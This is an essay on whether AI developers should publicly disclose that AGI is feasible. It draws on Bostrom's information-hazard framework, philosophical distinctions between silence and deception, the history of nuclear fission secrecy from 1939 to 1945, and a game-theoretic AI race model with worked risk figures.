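# Secrecy about whether AGI can be built, and the public's right to know

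## What is kept secret, and what the public is said to be owed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work. Several companies are openly trying to build one. People who fear the outcome have long disagreed about how much anyone should say about it in public. They disagree most sharply about sharing just the judgement that AGI is possible and may be near, which is hardly a technical secret.

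Some hold that it is dangerous to say publicly that AGI can be built. In its strongest form, their argument is that doubt keeps most governments and companies from making a serious attempt, since nobody spends billions on a project that may be impossible. Credible news that AGI is within reach would remove that doubt. More developers would then start work, each would have less time for safety because the others were close behind, and some of the newcomers might intend to misuse what they build. Nobody could take the news back. On this view, someone who thinks AGI is both achievable and dangerous should not tell the public that it is achievable.

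The opposing view is that the public should be told because it would bear the consequences. If AGI would upend the lives of nearly everyone, then nearly everyone has a stake in the decision to build it, but people cannot prepare for, vote on or object to something they have never heard of or do not take seriously. On this view, a few insiders who keep the prospect to themselves have made the choice for everyone else, however good their motives. The two views conflict because citizens need the same information that competitors would like to have. Either group would act differently if it believed that AGI was feasible.

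### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied most of the terms used to argue for silence. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People often shorten the term to "infohazard".

The definition covers only true information. A mistaken forecast that AGI is five years away could attract competitors just as well as a correct one, yet it falls outside the definition, and a forecaster usually cannot know whether his forecast is correct. The definition also requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published an explainer on the concept, notes that information can be hazardous even if no harm ever follows, and suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard" where nobody has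 a specific reason to expect harm. The group also corrects the common mistake of applying the term only to knowledge that hurts whoever learns it, which matters here because the worry about AGI is almost entirely about harm to other people.

Bradshaw (2020), in *Information hazards*, counts about thirty categories in Bostrom's catalogue and says the list is not exhaustive. The argument over AGI mostly concerns three of these categories.

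A data hazard lies in specific details, and Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details. For instance, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a "suitably prepared developer" requires. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will try to repeat it. The case for silence about AGI grows out of that remark, but the remark applies to developers who already have the money, staff and equipment and lack only the idea. The danger of announcing that AGI is feasible therefore depends heavily on how many such developers there are at the time.

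An attention hazard arises even when the idea is already in print. Bostrom imagines an adversary searching through a huge number of ways to do harm. If the defenders constantly talk about viral attacks, they narrow his search, because he can infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemicals. By 2011 people had been writing about the possibility of AGI for decades, and in the same paper Bostrom openly wrote that an AGI surpassing human reasoning would pose an existential risk. Silence could therefore mainly keep the idea from drawing attention and gaining credibility, which makes the AGI case closer to an attention hazard than to a secret idea in the strict sense.

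Bostrom also gave reasons to be cautious about suppressing information. Clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable and work harder on it. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom access to secrets is a source of status and power. Above all, the paper catalogues the ways true information can cause harm without weighing those harms against the benefits, and Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response would be to ignore the hazard. Calling a statement about AGI an information hazard therefore raises the question of whether to publish it, though people have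 sometimes used the label as if it settled the matter.

### Four things a speaker might reveal

"Talking about AGI" covers at least four different disclosures: that AGI is possible, how soon it might come, by what route, and how dangerous it would be. In 2017 Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, drew similar lines, treating openness as something with several dimensions, each with its own effects. (He had a further category, a project's goals and governance, where he generally welcomed openness.)

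In an interview cited in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that AGI was possible without revealing a method. He said that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". A rival could learn from this only that OpenAI considers the problem solvable, and would have to trust that Altman was not just promoting his company. The claim is more clearly useful to the public, because people who doubt that AGI is a serious goal have no reason to ask their representatives to act on it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which defines AGI more loosely as human-level performance across a range of tasks, quotes the 2024 congressional testimony of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Toner said that public and policy conversations often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the engineers pursue it as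 a serious goal.

Timing is a separate question, because someone who accepts that AGI is possible may still think it is a problem for the next century. Suppose a leading company disclosed that it expected AGI within three years. On Bostrom's analysis, this knowledge helps society plan, and in particular helps a government see when and where it would have to step in to keep control of the technology. It may also make a race worse, since a competitor who learns that AGI is close has a reason to hurry. Bostrom called the overall effect mixed.

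A data hazard would cover the route to AGI, meaning the training methods, the source code and the weights of a finished model. A parallel case shows how one might separate these details from the rest. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) considers a team that has built a system it believes to be conscious. It recommends that the team share what it has learned but generally not publish the full technical details, because other people could then copy the system and mistreat it. Vetted experts and authorities could still see the sensitive part. The stakes differ with AGI, but the same division works, because the weights would help a rival enormously and tell a voter almost nothing useful. Bostrom's main objection to openness about science and code was that it could bring competitors so close together that the leader could no longer pause for safety without falling behind.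 Secrecy about these details also has a real drawback, because outside researchers need detailed access to find flaws, and Bostrom thought developers were more likely to fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities.

Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported on a letter in which current and former staff of those companies warned of the risks of advanced AI. Knowledge about danger seems the easiest kind to share, and Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition is hard to satisfy because proof that a system is dangerous is very often proof of what it can do. If a laboratory shows that its model breaks ciphers, it also reveals that models can break ciphers. A bare verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would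 reveal less, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need the evidence itself. Her reason is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so safety standards cannot rest on a company's opaque judgement.

### Rivals, governments and the public

The value and the danger of a disclosure also depend on who hears it. An episode in late 2026 shows how much they can differ between audiences. It concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private, and not AGI, but it also centred on news that something is feasible, without the method.

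VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US administration and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. The public heard nothing for months. The NSA issued a warning on December 2, and three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that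 protects the internet, denied any immediate threat to the public, and said they were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

The government heard first. The public eventually learned that the weaknesses existed and that it was time to change systems, but not how to exploit the weaknesses. Foreign rivals learned whatever the public learned, since nobody can inform a whole country in confidence. Partial disclosure was still useful because organisations can replace vulnerable systems without knowing how the attack works, and the two companies brought their own migration forward from several years out to the first half of 2027. But it also had a drawback, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bostrom noted in 2011 that when partial information is the danger, the remedy may be to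 disclose more.

Disclosure can also reach one audience after another until everything is public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company disclosed an earlier attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026, gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and to industry partners, and then released full papers. The two cases were presumably handled differently because an attack on encryption that millions of people already rely on is worth far more to a thief.

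Choosing whom to tell is also a political decision. Bostrom foresaw in 2017 that some developers would aim their disclosures at the audiences they thought most constructive. Technocrats, he wrote, might fear that wide public engagement would produce more argument than understanding, as they thought it had in Europe's debates over genetically modified crops. Believers in direct democracy would answer that the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may have parochial interests. Telling a government is also not the same as telling the public. VandeHei also found that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them, but could not establish why the administration keeps this quiet.

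*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses "Plan A", in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends that the United States and China let each other see all AI research and then negotiate over what to ban. Most of the argument for secrecy assumes that rivals should be kept ignorant, but on this view their ignorance is part of the danger, because a country that cannot see what the other is doing has to worry that its rival is cutting corners and racing ahead.

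### Silence, refusal and deception

A person who believes that AGI is near can avoid saying so in several ways, which differ morally. The simplest is to say nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* sets out the argument that keeping someone "in the dark" differs from deceiving them, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing it is Riga. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also distinguishes withholding information from deception, which it defines roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs.

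People can deceive without lying, however. A laboratory head might tell a reporter, "We have nothing today that I would call AGI", hoping the reporter will conclude that nothing of the kind is coming. The statement may be true, but if the reporter draws that conclusion, the reporter has been deceived. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

Refusing to comment is more honest than misleading people with true statements, because the listener knows that an answer is missing. American agencies have a formal version, the Glomar response, in which they neither confirm nor deny that a requested document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds this defensible so long as the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place. Refusing to comment hides information only if people do it consistently. If a researcher talks freely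 about AGI timelines until they shorten and then declines to comment, an attentive rival can infer most of what he wanted to know.

Philosophers disagree about whether silence alone can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that it can, because letting a person go on believing something false can be a form of deception. Others say that a deceiver must do something to produce or sustain the false belief. Toner's testimony mentions people who take AGI for a marketing ploy. An insider who knows better and lets them go on thinking so has deceived them under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, but has only left them mistaken under the stricter one. The stricter definition seems fairer to a researcher with no special duty to inform anybody, but it is harder to accept for a company that regulators depend on to understand the technology.

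Silence can also arise without anyone deciding to keep a secret. Bostrom's 2011 catalogue includes a "signaling hazard," in which serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear for their reputations. The public ends up just as uninformed as it would under deliberate secrecy.

### Two grounds for disclosure

Those who want the public to know about AGI offer two kinds of reason, often without separating them. The first is that disclosure leads to better results. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises a 1989 essay in which Kantrowitz argued that the long-term harms of secrecy about adversarial technology outweigh its benefits, so that open societies end up with better technology and greater security. Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". Bengio and Stix (2025) also appeal to consequences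 in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, calling companies' private, internal AI development a serious threat to society.

The other argument is that people have a right to the information whether or not having it improves the outcome. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people. This objection would hold even if the technology turned out well, because the companies would still have acted without asking.

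The two grounds respond differently to evidence. If public talk of AGI turned out to have sped up a race and made a catastrophe more likely, the argument from results would become an argument for silence. The right to know would remain, though a large enough danger might outweigh it. Historical cases can therefore test the claim about results directly, but they can only show the downsides of honouring the right. The grounds also differ on who needs to know the facts. Informing a competent regulator might be enough for good results, but consent requires informing citizens.

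Neither ground clearly entitles the public to know how to build AGI. Voters can form a view on AGI without a copy of the weights, just as residents of a valley can decide whether they want a dam without seeing the engineering drawings. The most defensible version of the right to know covers whether AGI is possible, how soon it may come and how dangerous it would be. If the right is limited to these questions, most data hazards are no longer in dispute. The remaining dispute is over information about whether AGI is feasible, and over evidence of danger that also reveals that it is.

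The publicity principle, which Immanuel Kant put in its classic form in 1795, is a test for the rules under which people keep secrets. It requires that the makers of a policy could openly state it and defend it to those it binds. It allows particular secrets, so police may conceal the date of a raid if they could publicly defend the rule that lets them do so. It rules out a silence that works only while nobody knows it is a policy, which is close to what Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, was prepared to defend.

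## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945: keeping quiet about whether a bomb was possible

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop the world from learning that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. People on both sides of the argument about AGI cite the episode. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a history of it by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the history's purpose was to check whether the physicist Leo Szilard really foresaw nuclear weapons and successfully acted to reduce the risk. *Are you really in a race?* uses the same history to warn AGI developers to be careful whenever someone emphasises secrecy.

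At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch in exile, discovered that a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, called fission, releases energy. If each fission also released more than one neutron on average, and enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction would sustain itself. Whether a bomb or a power plant was feasible therefore depended first on how many neutrons each fission released. By early 1939 physicists everywhere knew about fission, but nobody had yet counted the neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep the answer secret. The count was a data hazard because it was a specific measurement, but it mattered mainly as evidence that a bomb or a power plant was possible at all.

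### Szilard's campaign

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. His British colleagues did think it premature, and on the evidence they were right. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a leading historian of nuclear secrecy, says that Szilard's scheme relied on a nuclear process that nobody then knew to exist. Secrecy would have been easiest in this early period, but the case for it was also weakest then.

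Szilard had a much better case for secrecy after the discovery of fission. He was by then in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, a refugee from Fascist Italy. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called that remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

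On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the most likely to run the same experiment. He suggested that they might need to withhold publication, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his own fission work, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

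The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for the experiment, which took an afternoon once he had the equipment. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding the papers from publication. Fermi disagreed, but said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the wish of the majority of the three. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi said there was nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that the crucial number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results, since the Americans would be able to read them while he could not read theirs.

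Under the plan that Szilard's friends cabled to Paris at the end of March, physicists would go on sending papers to journals, which would record the date to protect their claim to a discovery but print nothing until it was clearly harmless. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. According to Weart, the main thing still missing by then was the consent of the French.

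### Why Joliot refused

Around April 5 the French cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard tried once more, and within a day or two Joliot sent his final decision to publish. Weart reconstructs the team's reasons from its members' later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team could lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. And even if every laboratory complied, manuscripts passing around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists already understood why fission mattered.

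Some of this rested on mistakes. An American news agency, Science Service, had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already observed these neutrons, so the French thought the secret was out. They also thought laboratories everywhere were racing to do their experiment, when only Columbia was. They believed a bomb was at least many years away because they imagined one made from tons of natural uranium, and nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope that fissions easily. But they were right to doubt the pact, which required each laboratory to trust all the others, since any one of them could end it by publishing.

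Columbia gave up on secrecy soon afterwards. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided to publish partly because the results seemed to have leaked. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew them, but Szilard himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart traces the official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet one, to this paper. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. This is the episode's best evidence for the claim that news of feasibility draws in competitors. The paper gave no design for a bomb or even a reactor, but it still prompted people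 to write to their governments.

There are two reasons not to overstate this. Fission was already public, and a few laboratories had the skill and interest to count the neutrons, so silence might have delayed the result by months rather than years. The French paper also alerted scientists on what became the Allied side. Thomson later chaired the British committee that concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable, and Wellerstein regards that conclusion, rather than Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, as the turning point for the American programme.

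### The journals fall silent

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly carried on. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it yet. To put pressure on the government, he said he would publish unless it asked him not to and took some action of its own, and Einstein passed this on to the White House. The government held a meeting, at which an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

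That May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had carried out the first step of the process without seeing its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

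Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then succeeded where Szilard had failed. Breit sat on a committee of the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers on fission before publication. His group would clear the harmless papers and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. The sensitive papers would eventually be published with their original dates. The censorship was complete within weeks. Breit's terms were close to Szilard's, but he could work through the editors instead of asking every laboratory to trust all the others, and the German army was by then overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

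Breit's system worked as intended. Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, and the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021). The journal eventually printed the plutonium papers, but APS News (2024) could not determine how the journal's editor made that decision. He received a letter saying only in general terms that much could now be disclosed, and he may have waited for it or relied on his own judgement.

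The system also lasted far longer than anyone intended. In Wellerstein's account, individual self-censorship led to censorship by journals, then to government secrecy run by civilians, and by 1943 to military secrecy. He says the people who built each stage expected it to be temporary. Science for the People quotes him as saying that the scientists who first spread the idea of nuclear secrecy "considered secrecy anathema to their interests."

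### Did a missing measurement mislead Germany?

The largest benefit claimed for the silence of 1940 concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is cheap, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the value encouragingly low. Szilard suggested keeping the result quiet, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram sided with Szilard this time, and nobody published the number.

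In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, got a much higher value than Fermi and concluded that carbon would not work as a moderator. The Germans gave up on graphite, relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart argued that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his value. *Piles of piles* (2020) still attributes the German decision to Bothe's error.

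*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects this story, based on the original German reports. Pure carbon has a neutron absorption of about 3.2 millibarns. Bothe reported 9.2 for his graphite, and when Park and colleagues corrected an error that the Americans had also made, they still got 7.7. Bothe had therefore measured his sample reasonably well. The sample contained boron, which absorbs neutrons, and more of it than any graphite Fermi tested. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon in quantity.

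The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for its steelworks. Fermi's low value of 3.0 was partly luck. His colleagues got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

If Park and colleagues are right, publication would have told Bothe that carbon was suitable and that his sample was impure. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3 millibarns on theoretical grounds, and Hanle had found the impurities, so the Germans knew most of this and still had no pure graphite. The evidence supports little more than the possibility that an early hint would have led them to look for some in 1940, when the army was more patient. Withholding Turner's plutonium paper may have been more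 valuable, although McMillan and Abelson had already revealed part of what it contained.

It is also hard to credit secrecy with beating Germany. *Are you really in a race?* points out that the Nazis decided against a crash programme in 1942, so the main effect of the scientists' fear was to speed up a dangerous technology. Secrecy contributed to this because neither side could see how far the other had got, and the Americans kept racing after Germany had largely dropped out.

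### What Flerov noticed

Silence worked less well against the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium occasionally fissions without a neutron to start it. When Germany invaded in 1941, Soviet nuclear research stopped and Flerov left to train as an air force engineer. The Nuclear Museum records that he got special leave to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for restarting the work. The New York Review of Books, summarising the historian David Holloway, reports that Flerov then noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one.

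Flerov could draw the inference because the Americans had published freely until 1940. If the field had always been secret, there would have been no gap to notice. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the physicist who later led the Soviet project, similarly said that the complete lack of American reaction to Flerov's own discovery had helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes Golovin's account from a book by Herbert York.

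It is less clear how much the letter mattered. Holloway doubts that it would have made a difference by itself, and the Soviet government had better sources. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that soon after the German invasion Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts to develop a fission weapon. Until then the Soviet leadership had assumed that no such weapon was possible in the foreseeable future, although Soviet scientists had tried to tell them otherwise. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had argued that a chain reaction was achievable, mostly on the basis of papers published abroad. The Kremlin took more interest once it learned that two foreign governments believed the same thing and were secretly paying for the work.

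### What Congress was not told

The army took over in 1942, and the Manhattan Project kept its purpose from nearly everybody. *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps one per cent of the project's employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, counted seven members of Congress who had been officially informed as success neared. Vice-President Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president on Roosevelt's death in April 1945.

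Military security explains only part of this. Shapin notes that the project's leaders also feared for their funding, since elected politicians might decide that the bomb was a waste of money. An incident from 1940, when the prospect of congressional scrutiny delayed the work, suggests that they had reason to worry. Szilard recalled that the chairman of the government's uranium committee dissolved a technical panel that included him and Fermi. By his account, the chairman's reasons were that Congress might investigate if half a million dollars produced no chain reaction, and that it would look bad if foreigners had recommended the spending. The work then stalled for six months. By the time the project was spending hundreds of millions of dollars, most of the people entitled to scrutinise it did not know that it existed.

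The Soviet leadership knew about the project, and Stalin was better informed of its existence than almost all of Congress. In an October 1944 report (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1944), Soviet state security told Lavrenty Beria, the head of the police apparatus, that agents had supplied important data on the start of American uranium work in 1942 and 1943. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that America had a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed. He had probably already learned of it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb and spied for Moscow.

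### The Franck Report

Some of the project's own scientists objected before the bomb was used. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the University of Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the Secretary of War a memorandum now known as the Franck Report. Szilard had not necessarily changed his mind about the need for secrecy in 1939, since he had feared Germany then, and Germany had surrendered in May.

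The committee argued on practical grounds that secrecy would give America only a short lead. Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, however hard America tried to conceal it. According to CERN Courier, Franck and Szilard were telling policy makers at the time that the underlying ideas could not be kept secret, and that many nations would be able to make bombs if they could get the fissionable material. The committee believed that after America lost its lead, only international control could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such control required. It proposed to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of other nations.

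The Franck Report came closer to claiming that the public had a right to know. In it, the scientists described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not. They doubted that Americans, if they understood what the weapon did, would want their country to be the first to use it on civilians. On this argument, officials could not assume the public's consent when the public had never had the chance to refuse. The government did not take the report's advice, and it kept the report secret until 1946.

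### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The attack on Hiroshima on August 6 revealed what Shapin calls the biggest secret, that an atomic bomb was possible. Everyone now knew that America had built a working bomb in wartime and that another country with similar resources could presumably do the same. Competent governments no longer had to wonder whether money spent on a bomb would be wasted.

The Soviet response shows how much proof of feasibility mattered. Moscow had been receiving stolen documents about the bomb for about four years and had expanded its research during the war. But Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates Stalin's decision to make the bomb a high-priority industrial project to the weeks after Hiroshima. He set up a special committee under Beria on August 20, two weeks after the bombing, and by the late 1940s the effort employed hundreds of thousands of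 people. Proof of feasibility was not the only new factor, because the war had just ended and the bomb had become an obvious political threat.

Days after the attack, the American government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Wellerstein (2016), in *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report*, counts it among the more improbable things to come out of the war. The report covered the organisation of the work, the physics of chain reactions, the basic methods of making fissile material and a few bare facts about assembling a bomb. It left out the engineering detail and did not mention implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core, as in the Nagasaki bomb. Officials reasoned that everything in the report was already common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or was not essential to a country that wanted a bomb. It sold more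 than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation.

Smyth justified the report in its preface by arguing that citizens were ultimately responsible for the nation's policy and could exercise that responsibility wisely only if they were informed. The report made the same division that is proposed for AGI, in which the public learns that the technology exists and what it can do, but the method stays secret. But the public learned this only after two cities had been destroyed, so it had no say in whether to build or use the bomb.

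It was also hard to separate safe knowledge from unsafe knowledge. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had no secret information, deduced sensitive information from the official report in the autumn of 1945. They then compiled their seminar notes for publication. Vannevar Bush, who had done much to start the bomb programme, told Truman that September that the real secret lay in construction details and manufacturing processes, and that America could not keep scientific knowledge from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little sooner than the five years many of the scientists had predicted.

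### How far the comparison with AGI goes

Ord (2022) advises treating the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. Three differences between the bomb and AGI limit what we can learn from that history.

Nuclear physics in 1939 was a tiny field. Two laboratories were counting neutrons, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor. Even so, a single refusal in Paris was enough to end Szilard's plan. AGI research has no editor in that position, and several companies openly say they are trying to build it. Outsiders can also infer what these companies believe from their spending, much as the Kremlin did from British and American spending.

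Almost all the physicists feared the same enemy, yet Fermi, who had fled Fascism, resisted secrecy for more than a year. The physicists accepted it when France was collapsing. A wartime government can publicly defend a rule of military secrecy without revealing any particular secret, so the censorship of 1940 could pass the publicity principle, at least while the war lasted. It is harder to see what rule would entitle a company in peacetime to withhold its expectations about AGI from its own country's citizens.

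Finally, physicists could measure whether a chain reaction was feasible. Szilard detected the neutrons in an afternoon, and in December 1942 Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that a chain reaction could sustain itself. Until the spring of 1939, physicists had a specific number to hide, the number of neutrons released per fission. Nobody knows of a comparable number for AGI. A researcher who announces that AGI is near is making a judgement, which a sceptical government can dismiss as easily as the British dismissed Szilard in 1935. The evidence for that judgement comes largely from what existing systems can do, and anyone can see much of that by using them.

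## Race models: when knowing more makes a race more dangerous

With a mathematical model of a race, a theorist can change what the competitors know and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with the history of the race for the fission bomb. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) did this for AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were surprised to find that, in their model, a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

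### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build "the first proper AI", which the authors assume will be very powerful but don't define further. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

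A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A weak team can overtake a strong one by being more reckless if µ is small, but often cannot if µ is large.

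Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own ("private information"); or every team knows every team's ("public information").

In the no-information case, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

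- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The total gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More enmity or more teams make the race more dangerous, and a greater role for skill makes it safer.

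With private information, a team with capability c chooses safety s = c/k in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1. Weaker teams choose less safety because a weak team would rarely win if it were careful, so it gives up little by being careless. The risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

With public information, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth roughly s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety (again up to 1). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. If µ is larger, the risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

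Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
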